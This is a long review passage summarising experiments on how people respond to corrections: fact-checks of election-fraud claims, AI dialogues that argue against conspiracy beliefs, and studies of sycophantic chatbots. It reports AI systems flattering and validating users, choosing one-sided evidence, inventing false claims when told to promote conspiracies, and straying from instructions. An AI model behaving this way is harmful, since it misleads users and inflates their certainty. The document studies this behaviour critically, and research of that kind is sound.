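*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) tested whether the weight of a belief matters. The researchers used a large language model to ask people about their deeply held political attitudes and to identify a "focal belief", one that the person described as central to the attitude. The model then wrote a factual argument that challenged either the focal belief or a "distal belief", chosen at random. A distal belief was relevant to the attitude, but the person had not mentioned it. A third group received a placebo.

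In two large online samples, both kinds of argument weakened the belief they challenged, and both effects lasted at least a week. The arguments against focal beliefs changed attitudes more, and for longer. This supports the view that many fact-checks don't change attitudes because they correct facts that the attitudes don't depend on. Alternatively, people who have just given their main reason for a view and then seen it rebutted may feel some pressure to soften the view to be consistent, but that pressure would probably fade within a week.

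### Fact-checks of election-fraud claims

The belief that fraud cost Trump the 2020 election has been tied to loyalty to a leader more closely than most political beliefs. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues tested a correction of it in January 2021, the month Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. They randomly assigned a nationally representative sample either to read a shortened Associated Press article debunking five of Trump's fraud claims or to a control group. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three false statements and three true ones on a four-point scale. One false statement was that Trump would have won if there had been no fraud.

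The article lowered belief in the false statements by 0.20 points and raised belief in the true ones by 0.12. Its effect on the false statements was much smaller than the crime fact-check's, which is unsurprising after two months of intense argument about the subject. But the article made people better at telling true statements from false ones in every group the researchers examined, including Trump's admirers and people inclined to believe in conspiracies. The researchers do not report how Trump supporters rated the article, so the experiment provides evidence only about belief.

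*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports larger effects from an experiment on 871 Republicans just before the 2024 election. Those who received accurate information about elections had more confidence in the 2020 result, in the coming election and in American elections generally than a control group that engaged with general political information. The differences were between 0.6 and 0.8 standard deviations, against about 0.2 for the Associated Press article, although the two experiments asked different questions. The effects were just as large among highly engaged Republicans, who ought to have had the most counterarguments ready. The effects were still present two weeks later. Trump had won by then, which probably raised Republicans' confidence whatever they had read, but the control group had seen the same result.

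If corrections work even on this subject, the belief in fraud may survive partly because, as with other false claims, many people never see a correction. Lavigne and colleagues examined the web browsing of 1,596 Americans around the 2020 election. About 85% of views of fraud-related articles went to articles that questioned the claims, but only 42% of Trump supporters opened one of these, and only 4% opened a fact-check. Trump supporters who read a sceptical article were also twice as likely as Biden supporters to see one that left the claims unchallenged within the following week. This may have undone some of the benefit, though the browsing data cannot prove it. The data also leave out television and the text of social media posts, where many people probably saw both the claims and the rebuttals.

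## AI dialogues that argue against conspiracy beliefs

The experiments described so far used short corrections, and everyone in a group read much the same text. An AI model can instead answer the reasons a person gives for a belief, and keep answering when the person objects. This should be a harder test of whether contradiction backfires, because Nyhan and Reifler suspected that people strengthen a false belief by arguing for it in their heads, and someone in such a dialogue has to write those arguments out. Yet the dialogues lowered belief in nearly every experiment.

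### The procedure and the 2024 results

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans recruited online to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence. Participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept those who answered 50 or more.

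A randomly chosen group then discussed the theory with the same model, which had their reasons and rating and was instructed to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The conversation lasted three rounds, or about eight minutes. The control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Everyone then rated the same sentence again. Comparing the two groups accounts for regression to the mean, which is likely among people selected for high ratings.

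Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change from the ratings they gave right after the conversation.

These figures come from the original article, which later needed correcting. Phelan reported in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had found inconsistencies in how they applied their screening rules, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. In the main analyses of those data, which cover 2,044 believers, belief still fell by about 20% and the effect still lasted two months. Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots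 help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

### Telling people that the AI is an opponent

The original participants read beforehand that the AI was neutral, which may have kept them from getting defensive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this and several other explanations in two experiments with 2,193 people. The first experiment used GPT-4 with 1,290 participants and compared the standard dialogue with seven variations that each changed one feature. The differences in the last column adjust for how strongly people believed the theory at the start.

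| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief | Difference from standard (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | | 10.9 | |
| Debate | Told participants that they would debate the AI | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Aim disclosed | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Information only | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
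| Short replies | Told the AI to be as brief as possible | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| No evidence | Told the AI not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| General summary | Left the participant's evidence out of the rated sentence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Early rating | Took the first rating before asking for evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |

The last two versions check whether the ratings measure belief in the theory itself. If the rated sentence includes a person's evidence, a lower rating might mean only that the person has given up one bad argument and still believes the theory. That explanation looks wrong, because belief fell about as much when the sentence left the evidence out.

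The second experiment had 903 participants, used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and added an untreated control group, which the first had lacked. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 1.4 points in the control group, who talked about pets, firefighters or the medical system. A single tailored message with no chance to reply lowered belief by 11.8 points. After the dialogue, average belief was 66 out of 100, and most people still leaned towards their theory. But 23% of those who started above 50 ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

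Neither announcing the debate nor disclosing the AI's aim detectably weakened the effect. The disclosure result is also slight evidence against participants just going along with the researchers. Knowing the AI's aim would have made that easier, yet their conspiracy beliefs fell slightly less, if anything.

The experiment was too small to compare the versions precisely, however. The smallest true difference that a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is:

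*detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error*

The smallest difference the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting is the standard error multiplied by 2.8, the sum of 1.96 for the 5% significance threshold and 0.84 for the 80% chance. The standard error for the debate version was 2.26, so that difference was 6.3 points, or 58% of the standard version's effect. It was about 6 to 7 points for all six versions that did not differ detectably from the standard one. If calling the exchange a debate had halved the effect, the experiment would have missed this roughly a third of the time.

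An average backfire would have been much easier to detect, because open disagreement would have had to more than cancel the whole effect. The 95% interval for the fall in belief runs from 8.0 to 15.7 points in the debate version and from 5.7 to 12.5 in the version that disclosed the AI's aim. Even the lower ends are well above the 1.4-point fall in the second experiment's control group.

Neither version tested a hostile AI. The researchers changed only what participants read beforehand and gave the AI the same instructions as in the standard version. Participants in both groups still read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", which is an odd description to pair with an announcement that it will debate them. A sarcastic or contemptuous AI might well do worse.

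### Contradiction without evidence

In the version without evidence, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy. It asked one participant, who thought the US government had orchestrated the destruction of the Twin Towers, to imagine the heartache of the victims' families. The participant's rating stayed at 60. Conversations in this version averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

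Belief fell slightly among people who were told they were wrong and given almost no reason to agree. If contradiction alone were enough to harden a belief, it should have risen. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.4 to 6.3 points, so the true effect may be close to zero after allowing for the usual drift.

A friendly manner seems to have mattered much less than evidence. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, rate the strategies in the AI's first messages. When told only to inform, the AI made far less effort to build rapport, but belief fell by about as much as in the standard version. Across the four versions in this analysis, belief tended to fall more when the AI rebutted claims with facts and cited sources, but rapport had no detectable association with the size of the fall. These associations are weaker evidence than the randomised comparisons, because the AI may choose its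 strategy partly in response to the person it is talking to.

Whether people think they are talking to a machine also seems to make little difference. In an experiment with 955 people, reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), those who believed they were talking to a human expert lowered their belief ratings about as much as those who believed they were talking to an AI.

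### The most convinced and the most distrustful

In *Just the Facts*, belief fell at every level of initial conviction, including among the most convinced fifth of participants. Ratings that start near 100 have little room to rise and reveal a backfire, so they would be more likely to fall than rise even if the AI had no effect. But the second experiment found no sign that the gap between the dialogue and control groups was smaller among people with stronger initial beliefs.

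The researchers measured a belief's importance on a separate scale, so that measure avoids this problem. Among people who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview, the dialogue lowered belief by 9.8 points relative to the control group, compared with 14.7 points among everyone else. That difference could be due to chance, but one of the 2024 experiments found a similar weakening of the effect that was statistically significant. People probably do give up important beliefs less readily, but this is mild resistance rather than a backfire, since their belief still fell.

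Before the AI contradicted them, participants had also rated their trust in new AI technologies on a scale from 1 to 7. Costello and colleagues pooled the second experiment with the two from 2024, giving 2,594 people. The correction reduced belief by an estimated 14.1 points at the average level of trust. It still reduced belief, but by less, 10.7 points, for someone one standard deviation below that average, whose answer on the trust scale would fall between "disagree" and "somewhat disagree".

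The dialogues also reduced belief among people who thought the arguments they had previously heard against their theory were weak. Belief fell by 9.4 points relative to the control group among those who agreed most with that view (one standard deviation above average), and by 16.4 points among those who agreed least.

As in the earlier research on subgroups, belief rose in a few small groups. The researchers sorted the theories into 18 topics. Among 14 people whose theory was that Covid-19 vaccines cause serious harm, belief rose by 5.6 points on average after the AI argued against it. Among 17 people with theories about MKUltra, a real CIA programme of mind-control experiments, it rose by 0.6 points. With so few people and so many topics, a couple of rises are unsurprising. The vaccine result would still be worth testing on a larger sample, because earlier researchers reported problems correcting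 this kind of belief.

The 2024 paper also looked for hidden backfires with a model that estimated the effect for people with different combinations of characteristics. The estimated falls in belief ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points, so no group appeared to backfire. But like Guess and Coppock's model, this one could miss backfires unrelated to anything the researchers measured.

### Election fraud again

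Researchers have also tried AI dialogues on the belief that fraud decided the 2020 election. Before the 2024 election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud. Some talked to an AI that fact-checked the claim they had described and tailored its arguments either to the information they gave or to their values. Both kinds of dialogue left participants less confident in the claim than did an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was incorrect. Confidence fell most among people who had been surest of the fraud, though regression to the mean may explain part of that pattern.

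A less encouraging University of Maryland study, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, found that participants' views after the dialogues were indistinguishable from their views before. The study attributes this to distrust and to the certainty and moral conviction behind conspiracy beliefs. It also reports that the AI strayed from its instructions and made unsupported claims, which could equally explain the lack of change. Either way, the dialogues did not strengthen participants' belief in election fraud.

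Attitudes may sometimes change along with beliefs. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report that people who began with an unfavourable view of Jews became more favourable after the AI disputed their theory. Belief in a Jewish plot presumably affects someone's opinion of Jews more than beliefs about the crime rate affected Trump supporters' opinion of Trump.

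### What participants complained about

These experiments were designed mainly to measure belief, so they reveal much less about whether people liked being contradicted. Participants in *Just the Facts* did not rate how fair or pleasant the AI was, though other researchers have measured how much people enjoy talking to chatbots that agree or disagree with them. After the first experiment, participants could explain their reaction in a sentence or two. Those whose belief rating had fallen said what had persuaded them, and the rest said why they had not been persuaded.

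Across all versions except the one without evidence, 1,058 people gave an explanation that the researchers could use. Ratings had fallen for 584 of them and had stayed the same or risen for the other 474. Because the second group combines unchanged and increased ratings, we cannot calculate a backfire rate from it. Even with a separate count of the increases, we would need a comparison group, since some people's ratings rise without any correction.

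Many complaints were about substance. People said the AI repeated itself, gave no sources or did not engage with their argument. Others accused it of bias towards an "official story". One participant had "zero trust in AI", and another found the AI cold and said it was like reading a textbook. Some insisted that they already agreed with the AI, although it had disagreed with them.

Among people whose belief had fallen, 15% made at least one criticism, although the question had asked only what they found persuasive. A few whose rating had dropped slightly denied that the AI had persuaded them at all. However, 22% of people whose belief fell by 20 points or less made a criticism, compared with 6% of those whose belief fell further. The difference could be because people who dislike a message learn less from it, or because a message with poor arguments both annoys people and fails to persuade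 them.

Some people may have shown their irritation by leaving. In the second experiment, 5.1% of people quit during or after the standard dialogue without giving a final rating, compared with 0.8% of those who read a single message and 2.4% of the control group. Technical failures explain some of these departures but not the whole gap. When the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept the same belief, the dialogue still lowered belief by 12.5 points relative to the control group. A backfire among the 18 people who left the dialogue remains possible, but they were too few to change the overall result.

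### Ratings of an AI that argues for a conspiracy

Better evidence on ratings comes from experiments in which the AI sometimes argued for the conspiracy. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. Participants' average belief in the theory they named began at 55 out of 100.

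| | AI argued against the theory | AI argued for the theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in belief (0 to 100) | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 4.11 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 5.14 | 6.15 |
| Adversarial (−2) to collaborative (+2) | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Change in trust in AI (1 to 7) | +0.37 | +0.52 |

The two AIs moved belief by similar amounts, but people preferred the one that argued for the theory. They found its arguments stronger and its manner more collaborative, and they trusted AI slightly more afterwards. The differences in how people rated argument strength, new information and manner also appeared with the ordinary version of GPT-4o. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories participants named as false, so people gave lower ratings to the AI that usually made their beliefs more accurate.

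These differences are modest. People who talked to the disagreeing AI still placed it on the collaborative side of the scale, and their trust in AI rose. They were also undecided at the start, and firm believers might have judged the AI more harshly.

Agreement may not be the only reason for the higher ratings. The AI that argued for a conspiracy was free to invent evidence, and 27% of its checkable claims were plainly false, compared with 12% for the other AI. People won't have seen invented evidence before, and it can be made more striking than real evidence. The researchers suggest both explanations, but this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

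Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy then had a second conversation, in which an AI told them that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below its level before the first conversation. Participants may have found the extra belief easy to give up because the AI had only just talked them into it, but this blunt correction also did not backfire.

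### Short AI answers to factual questions

Most people who ask an AI to check a fact get a short answer rather than a debate. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested how such answers affect beliefs. They asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and statements of opinion. Participants first used a slider to rate the probability that a claim was true, from 0% to 100%, and could not leave it at 50%. They then read an AI's answer to a related question, such as where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and moved the slider again. The researchers varied how detailed the answer was and how confident it sounded.

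Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident answers also moved people towards the AI's position, but made them less likely to switch sides completely. A highly confident AI may therefore leave more people holding a false belief than a moderately confident one.

Participants moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often. The researchers call this "deviation", and it looks like a backfire. But when asked which side the AI was on, many of those who deviated got it wrong. Deviation was also more common when the AI sounded unsure, which may have led people to distrust the answer. Few people have a personal stake in where the Olympics took place, so wounded pride is an unlikely explanation. An experiment that counted every move away from a correction as a backfire would include moves by people who thought they were following the correction.

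## Chatbots instructed to agree or to disagree

The people who preferred an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory had been undecided about it at the start. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the preference for agreement on opinions that people already held. Participants discussed political issues with chatbots that either supported or questioned their views. They enjoyed the agreeing chatbots more and thought them unbiased, although these were the ones that made their attitudes more extreme.

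### Arguing about gun control with a chatbot

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the three experiments, which had 3,285 participants, roughly balanced between Democrats and Republicans. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to validate their perspective, and another with a chatbot told to question their beliefs and open them up to other views. A third group discussed it with GPT-4o as it normally behaves, and a control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were of their view, before and after the conversation.

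The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, added Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

The researchers measured extremity as well as certainty. Extremity is an attitude's distance from the middle of the scale, so supporters and opponents of gun control can both become more extreme at once. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small, about half the effect Coppock expects from a newspaper opinion article, though they came from one brief chat about issues on which most people had probably made up their minds.

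The paper's abstract states that the disagreeing chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty, but some press reports said they had no effect compared with the control group, which chatted about pets. The most likely explanation is that the two statements rest on different comparisons. People who talked to a disagreeing chatbot ended up clearly less extreme than people who talked to an agreeing one, by about five points if both of Iyer's figures use the same control group. The difference from the control group is only about half as large, so it could easily be statistically significant in one analysis and not in another. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) similarly summarises the paper as finding that agreeing and disagreeing chatbots "sometimes" shifted attitudes.

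Neither account describes a backfire, since people who talked to the disagreeing chatbot ended up either less extreme than the control group or no different.

Given a choice, people consistently picked chatbots that agreed with them over ones that disagreed. They also rated the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. But the researchers had told both kinds which side to take, so an impartial judge would have called them about equally biased. The Stanford students of 1979 made much the same mistake when they found fault mainly with the study that contradicted their views.

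People can recognise excessive agreement when asked about it directly. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, a very large gap for a psychology experiment. The gap was nearly as large for uncritical agreement alone. Perhaps people notice that a chatbot agrees with them but don't count this as bias, because they think their own view is correct.

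### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeing chatbot usually tells people that they have a good point and gives them facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, in which some agreeing and disagreeing chatbots provided facts and others only validated or challenged the participant.

When the chatbots provided facts, people who talked to an agreeing one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeing one. When the chatbots provided no facts, the researchers found no difference. Enjoyment, however, depended mainly on validation. As in the conspiracy dialogues, information accounted for most of the change in people's views, whichever direction they moved.

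Tone may still have some effect on attitudes. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. Participants saw search results that favoured or opposed the system, written in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the results strongly affected participants' attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller but significant effect. Few people know much about ranked-choice voting, so attitudes to it were probably easier to change than attitudes to abortion or guns.

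### How agreement can raise certainty without adding information

A chatbot can make people surer of an opinion by repeating it back to them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly well, if they do not realise how the chatbot chooses its evidence.

They model a person who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With two rival hypotheses, it can be written as:

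*new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the first is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the second is true)*

Suppose someone is trying to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. They think the rule has a 60% chance of being "even numbers going up by two" and a 40% chance of being "any even numbers". Suppose also that 10 sequences fit the narrow rule and 100 fit the broad one, including those 10. The person mentions the narrow rule to a chatbot and asks for another example, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12.

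The sequence 8-10-12 would be strong evidence for the narrow rule if the chatbot had picked it at random from all the sequences that fit the true rule. The chance of getting it would be 1 in 10 under the narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the broad one, so the odds in favor of the narrow rule should rise tenfold, from 1.5 to 15. The person's confidence in the narrow rule goes from 60% to 94%, and another such example takes it to 99%.

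But a sycophantic chatbot picks 8-10-12 because the person has just mentioned the narrow rule. It would have offered the same kind of example if the broad rule were true, so the example isn't evidence for either rule, and confidence should have stayed at 60%. An unbiased chatbot would have been much more useful, because if the broad rule were true, nine out of ten of its examples would have broken the narrow rule, and any one of those would have refuted it.

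Batista and Griffiths also prove that these errors cancel out across many people. If people mention each hypothesis in proportion to its probability, the average belief after talking to the sycophantic chatbot is the same as before, so the group gets no closer to the truth even though each person becomes surer of the hypothesis they suggested.

Unlike the usual account of biased assimilation, this explanation does not require motivated reasoning. People could dislike flattery and still be misled by how the evidence was selected.

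The researchers tested the idea by giving 557 people a version of this puzzle in which the true rule was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100, and received a new sequence from GPT-5.1.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
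| With no instructions about which to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

With no special instructions, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. Random sequences did far better, and people who received them became much less confident. That was usually an improvement, since most of their guesses were wrong. The size of this drop is uncertain because 16% of this group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

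A fifth group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate people enthusiastically and make them feel clever, with instructions modelled on those of Rathje and colleagues. In this group 11.8% found the rule, so praise did not clearly lower the success rate further.

When the chatbot's examples contradicted people's guesses, their confidence dropped, whereas a backfire effect would have raised it. But people have little pride invested in a number puzzle, so in that respect the experiment is a poor guide to politics.

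A long conversation could make matters worse. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another model of a perfectly rational user, in which the AI's validation encourages the user to propose a bolder version of the idea. The AI validates that too, and the user's confidence keeps growing. Because the users are imaginary, the result shows that such a spiral is possible but not how often it happens.

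### What ordinary chatbots do

GPT-5.1 misled people in the number puzzle, but ordinary chatbots have not consistently made people's views more extreme. In the gun control experiment, GPT-4o without instructions to agree or disagree did not make views significantly more extreme, which surprised Rathje and colleagues.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that ordinary AI advice can even bring people closer together. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how to invest money, or whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions on their own and others after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated the style of consumer products such as ChatGPT, and the other was also instructed to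 help people feel confident in their initial leaning.

The ordinary version was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning, and it tended to agree and flatter on all 30 decisions. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. The more sycophantic version brought them together less, but did not leave them significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people apart.

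This is probably because 38% of the considerations still pointed the other way, and some of them were new to the person. On questions with a correct answer, people also became more accurate and more confident in their decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot, so greater certainty is not always a sign of harm.

This also helps explain why the number puzzle had such different results. Each reply in the puzzle contained only one example, so when that example was chosen to fit the person's guess, the reply gave no evidence against the guess. A chatbot that flatters people but mentions a few good objections may do less harm than one that doesn't flatter them but leaves the objections out.

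### Being told that you were in the right

The most prominent study of agreeing AI, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged that person to be in the wrong, but participants did not know this. They then read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that either took their side or did not.

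The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after agreement than after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
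| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Agreement raised every rating but made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

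The agreeing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This omission resembles the one-sided facts in the political experiments, although here the replies left out how someone else might have felt. The omission was examined only in an exploratory analysis, which does not prove that it caused the change.

In one of the experiments, the researchers also told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, though an AI had written all the replies. Participants who were told a person had replied gave ratings about half a point to a point higher for quality, trust and wish to return. But whether the reply agreed with them affected their judgement of the dispute by about the same amount in both groups.

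It is harder to say how much damage the agreement did, because whether someone is in the right is partly a moral judgement with no official answer. The forum's verdict is a reasonable standard for the imagined disputes. But in the real disputes, some participants may well have been treated badly, and an AI that told them so would have been correct.

The experiments also had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so they measure only the difference between the effects of agreement and disapproval. Agreement may have made people surer, disapproval may have made them less sure, or both. Disapproval could even have made people slightly surer, if agreement had a larger effect in the same direction. That seems unlikely given the results of the political and conspiracy experiments, which did have control groups. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often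 took it as quiet approval.

### Three weeks of advice

A single conversation may give a misleading picture, because people could get tired of flattery or come to depend on it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, challenged them or stayed neutral, while a control group had none. The researchers chose personal situations in which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

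People in the agreeing group consistently felt better understood than people in the other two groups, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. They also had stronger intentions to act on the advice, which is a little worrying because their advice was more self-focused than the advice from the other versions. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

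Certainty, by contrast, stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. People who talked to the agreeing AI were more certain of their views than those who talked to the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who talked to the neutral one. The control group had no conversations to report on after each session, so we cannot tell whether the challenging AI lowered certainty or the other two raised it. There was no sign of the steady spiral described in the theoretical model, though three weeks may be too short to see one, and an AI with a memory might behave differently.

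Rathje and colleagues found that agreeing chatbots made people more inclined to see themselves as better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues also failed to reproduce this result. After three weeks, the agreeing and neutral groups did not differ significantly on this measure. People in the agreeing group were slightly more inclined to rate themselves above specific people in their lives, but this could be due to chance.

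The same team ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a personal conflict, people who had talked to an agreeing AI blamed the other person no more than people who had talked to a neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Part of the large gap that Cheng and colleagues found in their study of personal conflicts may therefore have come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. People may also have heard the neutral AI as agreeing with them, or blaming someone else may be too different from feeling in the right to compare the two results. Two of the researchers worked on both projects, so the disagreement is unlikely to reflect rivalry between research groups.

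The clearest drawbacks of agreement over the three weeks were social. People in the agreeing group were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family.

Although participants disliked being challenged, about 84% of those in the AI groups finished all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between the three versions. However, they were offered a bonus for finishing, while someone using a chatbot at home can switch to another.

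### Which chatbot people choose

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with all three versions, labelled only as models A, B and C, and then choose one to continue with. Participants chose the agreeing version 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than anyone else to say that it had given the most useful advice, and less likely than those who chose the challenging version to say that its advice was the most objective.

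This preference is real but far from universal, since 45% of people chose a version that did not simply agree with them.

People do not seem to want unlimited agreement either. In the experiment on everyday decisions, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that was weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as people want.

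The type of task probably matters too. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right answer, while someone describing a quarrel with a friend may mostly want sympathy. Conlon and Schwardmann compared two chatbots that both usually agreed with people, and did not include one designed to argue. Their participants could have been tired of flattery and still have disliked being told they were wrong.

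## Why ratings and beliefs come apart

People give lower ratings to chatbots that disagree with them, but the disagreement mostly does not make them more attached to their own views. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people in the United States discuss three policy questions with a chatbot, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. Some used a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and others used the same model without special instructions. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Yet they changed their opinions about equally often, in 36% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 38% with the ordinary one. Their opinions became more extreme in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with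 28% with the ordinary one.

### The main cases compared

The table shows how people responded to messages that contradicted them.

| Case | Belief | Rating | Attitude | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraqi weapons correction, 2005 (conservative students) | False belief rose from 32% to 64% | Not measured | Not measured | Same article, uncorrected |
| Flu vaccine correction, 2012 (very worried adults) | False belief fell from 70% to 51% | Not measured | Not measured, but fewer planned to vaccinate | No text |
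| Death penalty studies, 1979 | Camps reported moving apart | Unwelcome study rated worse | Camps reported moving apart | None |
| Death penalty studies, 2014 | Moved towards the evidence | Unwelcome study rated worse | Moved towards the evidence, but barely among opponents | Other mixes of reports |
| Crime fact-check, 2016 (Trump supporters) | False belief fell 0.86 points out of 5 | Fairness fell 0.24 points out of 4 | No detectable change towards Trump | Same article, no fact-check |
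| AI arguing against a conspiracy theory, 2026 | Fell 12.1 points out of 100 | Weaker arguments, less collaborative | Not measured | AI arguing for the theory |
| Disagreeing political chatbots, 2025 | Not measured | Less enjoyable, more biased | Slightly less extreme, or no change | Agreeing chatbots, and a chat about pets |
| Disapproving advice on conflicts, 2026 | Less sure of being in the right | Lower quality and trust | More willing to make amends | Agreeing advice |
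| Accuracy-first chatbot, 2026 | Not measured | Less respectful, satisfying and trustworthy | Changed about as often | Ordinary chatbot |

Only two rows of the table suggest that people's views hardened. One is a 1979 experiment with no comparison group, and the other is a 2005 result from 33 conservatives. The crime fact-check is the best single example of a message losing approval while correcting a belief, but it doesn't show why this happens.

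### Disliking people who disagree

The simplest explanation is that people find it unpleasant to be contradicted and resent whoever contradicts them. They rate the message poorly because of that feeling, even when its content changes their beliefs.

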